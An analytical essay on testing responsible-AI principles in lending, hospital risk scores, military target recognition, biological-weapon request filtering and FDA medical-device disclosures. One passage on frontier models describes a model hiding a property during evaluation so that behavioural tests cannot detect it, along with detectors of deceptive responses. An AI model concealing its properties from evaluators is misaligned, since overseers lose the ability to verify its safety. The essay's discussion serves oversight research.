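# Responsible-AI principles applied to medicine, weapons and frontier AI models: what can be tested

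## What the lists say, and what would make a principle testable

A principle list is a short published set of general values for artificial intelligence (AI), such as fairness, transparency, accountability and human oversight. Companies, governments and professional bodies wrote most of the well-known lists around 2018 and 2019, largely with consumer and administrative systems in mind, such as software that prices insurance or ranks job applicants. The same words now appear in rules for medical devices, in the Pentagon's AI ethical principles and in the safety policies of companies that build the most capable AI models. In these fields a single failure can kill many people, so it matters much more whether anyone could show that a system had violated a principle.

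### Where the lists came from

The practice of starting from a few principles comes from medicine, where doctors and research ethics committees had long used four: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. The AI field quickly adopted this format. According to *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024), publication of AI guidelines peaked around 2018 and interest then dropped sharply, partly because scandals continued after the publicized promises.

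The standard count comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, who collected 84 documents, 88% of them published after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain together accounted for 34, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. Eleven values recurred:

| Value | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms grouped under it |
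|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, diversity, accessibility, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, prevention of harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal information |
| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
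| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No value appears in all 84 documents, and they agree even less on what each value requires. Among issuers that called for transparency, some wanted companies to disclose source code, others the limits of the system, and others the money invested in it. Data protection offices tended to ask for audits (checks by someone other than the people who built or run the system), while companies preferred technical fixes. Few documents defined responsibility, and those that assigned it named developers, designers, "institutions" or the industry. Some demands also conflict. Larger and more varied datasets can reduce bias, but they are hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their own data.

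The most influential list is probably that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Forty-two countries signed it in May 2019, as AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported, and the OECD now counts 47 adherents. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised in 2023 and 2024) sets out five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It is not legally binding, and its wording is loose. AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety risks, and mechanisms for overriding or shutting down a misbehaving system should exist "as appropriate". The text gives no number for "unreasonable" and appoints nobody to judge it. The wording is loose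 because it had to suit 42 governments and every kind of AI system, but as a result a regulator cannot use it to prove that a particular system is in breach.

### Five things to settle before a test

British financial regulation shows how a principle differs from a rule. Firms must keep their promotions "fair, clear, and not misleading", but an advertisement can carry every required disclaimer and still mislead, as *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) points out. Software that checks only for the disclaimers therefore produces false confidence. The paper makes the same complaint about the EU AI Act, which classes credit scoring as high-risk but relies on prescriptive checks that do not capture "fairness" or "adequate human oversight".

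A principle becomes testable when someone could show that a named system fails it. For that, somebody has to settle five things beforehand:

1. What the test measures: which behaviour or outcome, of which system.
2. The measure: the statistic or procedure that turns the behaviour into a result.
3. The pass mark: the value the result must reach for the system to be acceptable.
4. The tester, and the tester's access: outputs only, internal documents as well, or the model itself.
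5. What follows from failure, for the system and for whoever runs it.

The first item requires more judgment than it seems to. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 people who build, study or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. Developers in that field look for signs of trafficking in online escort advertisements, but some of the signs they use also occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. Choosing which signs to use looks like an engineering decision, but it also determines which people the system will wrongly flag, before anyone has asked whether the system is fair. Do-Ngoc and Carmel conclude that people work out what a principle demands while they build the system, contrary to the usual picture in which engineers implement a finished principle.

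Credit scoring provides an example of the five items filled in. Upstart, an American lending company, uses a machine-learning model to assess loan applicants. The law firm Relman Colfax monitored the model's fairness from 2020 to 2024 under an agreement between Upstart, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (a civil-rights law organisation) and the Student Borrower Protection Center (an advocacy group).

The monitor, Relman Colfax, measured how the model treated applicants from groups that anti-discrimination law protects. It first checked for adverse impact, meaning a gap between groups in the model's decisions, and in 2021 it reported approval gaps for Black applicants that it called "statistically and practically significant". It then searched for a less discriminatory alternative, a version of the model that would narrow the gap and still predict repayment about as well. In its closing summary,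 Relman Colfax (2024) reported no quantitative evidence that the model's variables acted as close proxies for race or other protected traits, but it had found a less discriminatory alternative that it believed would likely have been viable.

The monitor was independent and had enough access to examine recent versions of Upstart's model and look for better ones. But Upstart updated the model before the analyses for the third report were complete, so the monitor recommended applying its methods to the new version rather than adopting the specific alternative it had found.

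Nobody had fixed the pass mark. American law on disparate impact requires a lender to adopt a less discriminatory alternative if it reasonably meets the lender's legitimate business needs, which leaves open how much accuracy the lender must give up. Relman Colfax wanted the comparison to allow for the uncertainty in how any model will perform. Upstart replied that the proposed model would "unacceptably compromise" accuracy and offered its own alternative, whose benefits the monitor did not validate. The final report, quoted in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*, calls the issue "critical". It matters because if an alternative must match the existing model exactly on one chosen metric, almost any alternative will fail over a negligible difference.

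Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but refused this one, and the monitorship ended in a published impasse. Law enforcement can go further. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations* describes a settlement over allegations that a lender had never tested its models for disparate impact and had sent rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. It is much easier to prove that a lender never ran a test than to prove that its models failed one.

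### What changes when a failure can kill many people

Principles are relatively easy to test in credit scoring because lenders make many decisions and errors are rarely fatal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between approval rates of 50% and 45% at the usual 5% significance level, a monitor needs about 1,600 applicants in each group.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to test for catastrophic failures, which are rare and irreversible. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) puts the requirement for safety-critical systems at around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour of operation, which AI components alone cannot currently guarantee. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁸, a tester needs that chance to be no more than 0.05 when λ equals 10⁻⁸, which gives T ≈ 3/λ, or 300 million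 hours without a failure. That would take one machine about 34,000 years, or a thousand machines running at once about 34 years. Engineers of conventional systems therefore also rely on other evidence, such as formal verification, fault tolerance and known operating limits. Sifakis objects that published AI guidelines state requirements without supplying comparable methods for validating them.

Opponents also adapt. If they learn what a targeting system recognises, they will disguise their vehicles, and a pass on last year's images is then weak evidence that the system still works. With the most capable AI models, the problem can come from the model being tested. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, observe that a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had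 it. The likelihood ratio between the two cases is 1, so the result gives no reason to think either more likely than before.

Secrecy also limits testers' access. Armed forces classify their test results, and companies keep their models' internal parameters secret. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Under current rules, outside testers lack the access needed to repeat it.

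Speed weakens human oversight. A loan officer can leave a doubtful file until the morning, but an air-defence crew may have only seconds, which is too little time to do much except accept or block the action the system proposes. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output but, as Seth and Sankarapu note, it sets no threshold for how faithful an explanation must be and no method for checking. The lack of a threshold matters more when overseers have little time.

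The last difference is what affected people can do about a system's output. Under one OECD provision, developers and operators should give people harmed by a system enough information to challenge its output. This suits a rejected borrower, who gets a letter and can complain or try another lender. People killed in an airstrike cannot do any of this, and they never agreed to be subject to the system. Complaints also reveal many errors in consumer systems, so where there are no complaints, someone has to look for failures deliberately.

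Few systems have all five features. A hospital can count its errors, and patients can sometimes sue, but deaths are as irreversible there as in war. Scholars have begun adapting the principles to particular fields. *From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) offers a method for doing this in defence.

### Whether principles can do this work

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, made the best-known case for doubting the lists while their number was still growing. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), he argues that four general principles worked tolerably well in medicine because of four supports that AI development lacks.

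Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to put their patients' interests first. AI companies owe their principal duty to shareholders, and AI development has no equivalent of the patient. Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association issued its first code of ethics in 1847, and the Nuremberg Code followed in 1947, after Nazi experiments on prisoners were exposed. With each scandal, the profession formed a more exact idea of what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such history to draw on.

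The third gap, the one closest to testing, is in turning principles into day-to-day requirements. Medicine does this through ethics committees, licensing boards and accumulated precedents, and Mittelstadt found no proven equivalent in commercial AI development. He writes that principles "remain vacuous until tested", and that agreement on a principle does not carry over to the requirements people derive from it. Two companies can sincerely endorse fairness but define it in incompatible ways, and each then needs a separate justification for its definition. Lastly, a negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, while a software engineer who breaks a professional code can lose membership of a society but carry on working.

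The comparison fits some fields better than others. Makers of medical devices already answer to a regulator, and armies have professional traditions and laws on the conduct of war. Companies building general-purpose models look most like the developers Mittelstadt describes, since their products serve no single aim and their engineers don't need a licence.

Defenders of the lists reply that they were meant to give organisations a common vocabulary and to guide later standards, not to serve as tests. The OECD text supports this reading, because it asks governments to promote technical standards and comparable indicators. *From What to How* (2019) grants that the gap between principles and practice is large, but argues that designing AI together would be harder without a common framework. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes using a company's declared principles as a "North Star"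 for internal checks before a model's release. Mittelstadt had already allowed that the approach could count as a success if AI ethics produced a unified regulatory framework with clear duties towards users.

The EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use the OECD's definition of an AI system in their rules or guidance, and Seth and Sankarapu count seventeen governance instruments that at least thirteen jurisdictions have enacted or strengthened since the OECD list. A shared definition makes rules easier to compare, but it is little evidence that any system has become safer. Adopting principles may also do little to change behaviour. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that merely having a professional code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour, and that codes worked only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced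 them.

By 2026 the criticism had changed because tools were no longer scarce. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, reviewed the OECD's catalogue as of July 2025 and found 938 tools for trustworthy AI, including 24 certification schemes or quality marks. The tools concentrate on transparency, fairness and robustness, with far fewer for explainability or digital security, and the marks mostly apply after developers have built the system. Papademas and colleagues suspect that toolmakers have focused on what is easiest to measure. Their figures count catalogue entries and don't measure how many of the tools anyone uses, or how many work.

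Seth and Sankarapu accept that outside testers can check a model for demographic bias, or for robustness within stated bounds, by observing what it does. They object to rules that treat the same kind of evidence as proof that a model has no hidden objectives. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. In each of the seven they studied most closely, checking at least one safety claim would take more access than independent testers had. They acknowledge that the grading involves judgment, and they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal texts. They consider the objection that aviation and medical devices manage well enough with behavioural tests and a structured safety argument. They answer that physics and chemistry limit how an aircraft or a medical device operates, and that nothing comparable yet limits a frontier model. They want developers to let outsiders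 examine the inside of the model, starting with voluntary trials. If the results are not reproducible, they want lawmakers to narrow the safety claims they ask developers to substantiate.

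## Fairness in a hospital algorithm and in a target-recognition system

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use software to predict which patients need one most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

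### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

The researchers used a large academic hospital's records for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They had the algorithm's inputs and scores, along with each patient's later diagnoses, laboratory results and bills. Outsiders seldom get all of this for commercial software. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th.

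At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia at the same score. The team simulated a correction by replacing White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The exact figure depends on measuring need by the number of chronic conditions, though the laboratory results also indicate greater need among Black patients.

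The algorithm predicted what each patient would cost over the next year, without using race, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. It forecast cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and childcare, and to mistrust and bias between doctors and Black patients. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, an accurate forecast of cost was bound to understate how ill Black patients were.

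The team confirmed this by training new versions that differed only in the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the outcome was total cost, and 26.7% when it was flare-ups of chronic conditions. The version that predicted flare-ups was worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the version that predicted cost. So a hospital that mainly wanted to save money had some reason to prefer the original.

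Doctors made the final decisions on most patients but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Selecting at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and selecting the sickest among them would have made it 26.9%.

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which reproduced the result in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they tried an outcome that combined health with cost. Black patients' excess of chronic conditions over White patients with the same scores fell from 48,772 to 7,758, a drop of 84%.

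The researchers could measure fairness here because they could compare patients' scores with something that later happened to them. They also had an obvious standard, that patients with equal scores should be equally ill. But they chose the measure and the standard themselves, the software was already in use across the country, and the manufacturer cooperated voluntarily. If they had tested for equal cost at equal scores, which was the designers' aim, the algorithm would have passed. Health care still has no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking deployed models for bias, according to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*.

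### Equal error rates and equal predictive value

People who agree on the outcome can still disagree about what counts as treating two groups equally. For a system that flags some cases, the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of real cases it misses. Two possible standards are *equal error rates*, where both rates are the same in every group, and *equal predictive value*, where a flag is correct equally often in every group.

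These definitions conflicted in the case of COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was correct about equally often for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true, and that in this case they more or less had to be, because the two groups had different base rates. A base rate is the share of a group that has the property being predicted. In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended.

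The proof is short. Call the base rate p, the false positive rate FPR, the false negative rate FNR and the predictive value PPV. Correct flags then make up p(1 − FNR) of the group, and false flags make up (1 − p)FPR. The ratio of false flags to correct ones is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of predictive value. Equating the two and rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

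If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate (FNR) but different prevalence (p), their false positive rates must differ. The only useful exception is a system that produces no false positives.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They considered two conditions. The first, calibration, is that a score of, say, 30% means a 30% chance of the outcome in each group. The second is that people with the same true outcome get the same average score in each group. Both can hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, and both can nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a tool can still sometimes issue calibrated scores alongside yes/no recommendations with equal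 error rates. By Chouldechova's equation, though, the recommendations will be correct more often in one group than in the other.

In an invented example, a target-recognition system is used in two regions with 1,000 vehicles each. In both regions, it detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 100 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles | 900 | 990 |
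| Military vehicles flagged (95%) | 95 | 9.5 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged (5%) | 45 | 49.5 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are civilian | 32% | 84% |

The recogniser has the same error rates in both regions, so a civilian driver runs a 5% risk of a false flag in either. But most flags are right in region A and most are wrong in region B, so a crew that learned to trust the flags in A would be misled by most of them after moving to B.

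Engineers could aim for equal predictive value instead. If the recogniser still caught 95% of military vehicles, they would have to cut its false positive rate in B from 5% to about 0.45%. A civilian driver in A would then be eleven times as likely to be flagged as one in B, and could fairly complain. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recommends that developers choose the measure that suits the use and say openly what they gave up. This is reasonable, but it leaves the choice with the developer. Neither measure limits the harm. A recogniser that wrongly flagged 30% of civilian vehicles in both regions would still have equal error rates.

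The example also assumes, generously, that performance in one region carries over to another. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) tested four detectors on aerial photographs of Utah. Versions trained on Utah scored at least 25.7% higher on a standard measure of detection accuracy than those trained on New Zealand. The performance of street-level systems also varies by place. *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation* (2024) attributes between 19% and 88% of the geographic gap in detecting buses, trucks, bicycles, motorcycles and riders to misclassification, but reports little such gap for cars and people. These studies concern civilian vehicles and don't give error rates for any weapon, but they suggest that a test in one region is weak evidence about performance in another.

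### What the law of war asks

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, judges an attack by who or what is targeted and the harm to civilians, not by whether two groups fare equally. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sets out the rules for targeting. Under the rule of *distinction*, forces may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precautions* require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and minimise civilian harm, and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that it would break the other rules.

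The law of war requires soldiers to treat combatants and civilians differently, whereas a loan officer who treats two classes of people differently may be breaking the law. The law of war also applies to each attack separately, so a commander in region B cannot justify hitting a civilian lorry by showing that the recogniser makes the same proportion of mistakes in region A. The commander needs to know whether this particular vehicle is military, and a flag that is wrong 84% of the time is weak evidence of that on its own. Predictive value therefore matters more directly for verifying a target than equal error rates do, although 32% would also be a poor basis for an attack.

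The law places a duty on particular people, who can breach it through negligence even if they meant no harm, but it sets no passing threshold of its own here. SIPRI treats it as an open question how certain an attacker must be when AI helps to verify a target, and what corroboration the attacker needs.

The ban on "adverse distinction", which forbids unfavourable treatment on grounds such as race, religion or sex, comes closer to fairness. It clearly protects people in the power of a party to the conflict, such as prisoners of war. Some states and legal experts think it also covers targeting, but that is unsettled.

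### The Pentagon's word: "equitable"

The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee to the Secretary of Defense, saw the difficulty and avoided the word "fair" in its *AI Principles* (2019). It recommended "equitable" as one of five principles. Under this principle, the department should take "deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias" in combat and non-combat systems, where that bias would "inadvertently cause harm to persons".

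To explain its position, the board cited a Pentagon maxim that fights should not be fair and argued that an unfair advantage deters enemies from starting one. It specified "unintended" bias because "not all bias is bad". It wanted systems "appropriately biased to target certain adversarial combatants more successfully" and to spare civilians as far as possible. A recogniser that reacts to tanks and ignores tractors has this desirable kind of bias.

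The board also thought that the principle might apply more to non-combat systems, since the department already intends to harm its adversaries when that is lawful and ethical. Its examples are administrative. Promotion software that learns from biased personnel records could hold back service members it was meant to help. In Idaho, an automated tool for allocating disability benefits relied on flawed data and produced disproportionate results for different groups. A judge ruled in 2016 that the programme violated due process.

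The wording is hard to test because it asks for steps rather than a result. As in lending, an inspector could more easily prove that a programme office took no steps than that its steps were inadequate. The word "unintended" is also hard to test, because a measurement can show a difference between groups but not what the designers meant. The simplest remedy would be for developers to write down in advance which differences the system should respond to. A tester could then count any other harmful difference against the system.

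For a vehicle recogniser, such a test could measure the false positive rate for civilian vehicles in each region and for each type of vehicle the system is likely to encounter. Capping the rate for every group would make more sense than requiring equal rates, which engineers could achieve by making the system worse for everyone. The tester should also report predictive value at a realistic base rate, so that operators know how much to trust a flag.

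The sample sizes needed are manageable for vehicles. If a recogniser makes no false flags on 59 independently chosen civilian vehicles, the tester can be 95% confident that the true false-flag rate is below 5%. Confirming the 0.45% rate needed for equal predictive value in region B would take about 660 civilian vehicles with no false flags. Each region and vehicle type needs its own sample. Data on people are much scarcer, and SIPRI notes that training sets often contain too few examples of combatants surrendering.

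### The case that bias still matters in targeting

SIPRI's report is the best answer to the view that fairness is the wrong idea for weapons and that the law already covers anything worth keeping in it. The report defines bias in military AI as an unintended inclination towards or against certain people that is "systemic and unfair", and describes how such a bias could get civilians killed.

A target-recognition system may mistake protected people for targets. Software that learns to treat groups of young men carrying weapons as fighters could flag hunters, or guests firing into the air at a celebration. Where fighters wear no uniform, designers might count prepaid phone cards as a sign of membership in an armed group, though civilians in some places commonly use them. A person with a hearing or intellectual impairment may not respond to a warning, and a system could classify that as hostile.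 One hypothetical munition in the report holds fire when it detects arms raised above the head, but would not recognize the surrender of someone who signals it in another way.

A system may also fail to detect that civilians are present. Software that estimates civilian presence from phone activity will undercount people with few phones, much as the hospital algorithm, which used cost as a proxy for illness, made patients who received less care look healthier than they were. Even if the software measured phone activity perfectly, a commander would see fewer civilians than were present and underestimate the harm an attack would do, so the proportionality judgment would be wrong. Old data can cause a similar undercount. The share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict, so population data collected before a war may leave many of them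 out.

A weapon trained only on images of male fighters might overlook female ones. A general fairness test would count this error, but the SIPRI report does not pursue it because it poses no humanitarian risk. The report focuses on errors that endanger people the law protects, a standard that is narrower than equal treatment and much easier to justify in a war.

Bruun and Bo (2025) argue in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* that the legal duty bias is most likely to affect is the duty to take precautions, because a careful military would look for foreseeable bias. If planners leave a minority out of the data when they could have anticipated the consequences, they may breach this duty without intending any harm. Other lawyers reply that the law gives armies wide discretion over how they describe targets. SIPRI answers that this discretion does not cover criteria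 that are unreasonable and produce foreseeable, systematic errors. That argument seems sound, but it depends on somebody having measured the errors. SIPRI suggests that states test for discriminatory outputs in their legal reviews of new weapons.

SIPRI's evidence is limited to published literature, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical systems. The report therefore shows how these failures could happen and which rules they could break, but not how often they have occurred in deployed systems. One of its remedies, collecting representative data about a local population, may require more surveillance of that population. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas altogether.

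### A model that could help someone make a biological weapon

Fairness is much less useful as a principle when the danger is that a general-purpose AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. A model would treat its users equally whether it gave them all the same dangerous instructions or refused them all. Most of the people at risk are not users, and fairness doesn't specify how much help is too much. Non-maleficence at least addresses the right concern, but it doesn't set a limit either.

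A company that filters requests about biology will block some legitimate scientists, and it may more often block those who write in certain languages or work in certain countries. A fairness test could measure this difference with ordinary research questions. It could not establish equal predictive value, because nobody knows how many requests from each group are malicious. Real users would also attempt too few attacks for the company to compare how many it misses from each group, so it would have to rely on simulated attacks.

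Chouldechova's equation also shows that the filter would wrongly block far more requests than it would wrongly allow. Suppose that 10 requests in every million come from someone planning an attack, and that the filter is as accurate as the invented vehicle recogniser. It would catch 9 or 10 of those requests and block about 50,000 harmless ones. Spreading the wrongful refusals evenly among countries would be fairer to biologists, but it would not stop any attacker the filter missed.

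## Transparency in AI medical devices: what audits of public records found

Transparency appears in more lists of AI principles than any other value, and medical devices are one of the few areas where outsiders can check whether a transparency principle changed anything. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical devices for sale in the United States and publishes a list of those that use AI, with summaries of the evidence for them. In October 2021, it and the Canadian and British regulators issued ten principles for developing such devices, one of which concerns the information users should receive. Several research teams have since examined the public summaries to see what companies disclosed.

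### How a device reaches the American market

The FDA classifies medical devices by risk, from Class I (low) to Class III (high). Most AI devices are in Class II and reach the market through 510(k) clearance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the manufacturer must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance testing to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. For example, a company with new software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms could compare it with an earlier program that does the same job. The company does not normally have to run a trial on patients.

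The other two routes have stricter requirements. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can go through the De Novo route, where the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. A Class III device needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) found only two Class III devices among 692 AI devices.

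Critics of 510(k) clearance worry about chains of predicates. If FDA cleared device C because it resembled B, and B because it resembled A, then weak evidence for A carries over to C. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, but they also say that trials are difficult in practice because companies revise software so often that they may replace the version being tested before the trial ends.

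### The ten principles

FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), issued with Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), asks developers to:

1. draw on several disciplines throughout the device's life;
2. follow good software engineering and security practice;
3. use study participants and data that represent the intended patients;
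4. keep training data independent of test data;
5. use the best available methods to establish the reference answers for training and testing;
6. fit the model's design to the data and the intended use;
7. focus on how well the human and the AI perform together;
8. test the device under clinically relevant conditions;
9. give users clear, essential information;
10. monitor the model in use and manage the risks of retraining it.

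Most of these principles are more exact than any in the OECD's list. An auditor with access to the data could test the fourth by checking whether any patient appears in both the training and test sets. Testing the seventh requires experiments with clinicians, because documents alone cannot show how people use a device.

The ninth principle, on transparency, lists what users should know about a device: its intended use, its performance for "appropriate subgroups", the data used to train and test it, the inputs it accepts, its known limitations, and how to interpret its interface and fit it into clinical work. Users should also hear about updates and have a way to report concerns. Anyone can check whether a document contains these items, but the regulators did not say how many are enough, who should check, or what happens to a company that leaves some out. They offered the principles as a foundation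 for good practice, and manufacturers don't have to follow them.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) adopted its own version in January 2025, and FDA now directs readers to it. Al-Faruque and Mezher's *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (2025) called it "practically identical" to the first, but some of the small differences matter for testing. IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) adds the device's benefits and risks and the study methodology to the information users should get, and developers should now consider whether users will rely on the device too much. It also weakens the 2021 requirement that data collection "should ensure" that the data represent the intended patients, changing the wording to "aim to ensure". IMDRF describes the document as a "call to action" to regulators and standards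 bodies.

Later guidance is more detailed. MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024) introduced a separate set of transparency principles, issued by the original three regulators. FDA's text of these principles recommends disclosing known biases, ways the device can fail, confidence intervals, and patient groups poorly represented in the data. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) links each of the ten principles to stages in a device's life and gives examples of metrics and labelling. This is closer to a test, but the framework is not yet final and the metrics are only examples.

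### What companies disclosed before and after 2021

A review published in November 2025 comes closest to directly testing whether the principles changed behaviour. The researchers created the AI Characteristics Transparency Reporting (ACTR) score, which counts how many of 17 categories of information a device's public summary reports. The categories cover how the developers built the model and how well it performed. The researchers scored the summaries for 1,012 AI devices that FDA had authorised by the end of 2024.

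The average transparency score was 3.3. Nearly half the devices had no reported clinical study, and more than half had no reported performance metric. The score rose by 0.88 points after the 2021 principles (95% confidence interval, 0.54 to 1.23).

The rise is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is about 5% of the scale and leaves recent summaries at roughly 4 out of 17. The principles may not account for all of it. FDA published an action plan for AI software in January 2021, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two documents from each other or from growing interest in AI bias. The score also gives credit for reporting a result, whether good or bad, so a device with poor published accuracy would outscore an otherwise identical one that published no accuracy figures. That is reasonable for a measure of transparency, but the score is little help in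 judging which device is safer.

In the earlier audit, Muralidharan and colleagues read the summaries of 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 and recorded which facts companies had left out. They chose the facts to look for from a reporting checklist for clinical trials of AI.

| Item in the public summary | Devices (of 692) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What the device is for | 678 | 98.0% |
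| A performance study before authorisation | 487 | 70.4% |
| Detailed results of performance studies | 319 | 46.1% |
| Machine-learning technique | 219 | 31.6% |
| Any demographic data on test patients | 153 | 22.1% |
| Age of the intended patients | 134 | 19.4% |
| A prospective study after authorisation | 62 | 9.0% |
| Race or ethnicity | 25 | 3.6% |
| Link to a scientific publication on safety and efficacy | 13 | 1.9% |
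| Socioeconomic data | 6 | 0.9% |

Almost every summary includes the device's intended use, probably because a manufacturer must state it to claim equivalence to a predicate. Disclosure is less common for facts that the 510(k) comparison doesn't require. Few summaries report race, which matters because Obermeyer and colleagues needed data on patients' race to find the bias in a hospital algorithm.

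Reporting of race seems to have improved since. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that, of the 168 summaries for devices authorised in 2024, 26 (15.5%) reported race or ethnicity and 43.5% reported sex. This fits the modest rise in the ACTR score, although different teams did the counting.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered almost the same set of devices as Muralidharan's team and found no demographic characteristics of the study population reported for 95.5% of them, compared with 77.9% in Muralidharan's audit. The two teams presumably disagreed about what counts as reporting demographics, for instance whether an age range is enough. To enforce the ninth principle, FDA would first have to settle such definitions.

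Public information about AI medical products is also limited in Europe. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023) cites a survey of 100 AI products with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. Only 36 of them had peer-reviewed evidence of their performance. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) scored the public documentation of 14 healthcare AI products. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, and the four products without scientific publications had the lowest scores.

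### How many devices have a trial behind them

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trial evidence on all 1,357 AI devices that FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They collected trial registrations from links in FDA's summary pages, then searched a database of medical publications for results. They found registered trials for 34 devices, posted results for 12 and peer-reviewed publications for 12. Trials of three devices had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live normally. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy.

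Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the 34 trials. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials. Nine trials reported results for any subgroup of patients, and three of those reported results by race or ethnicity.

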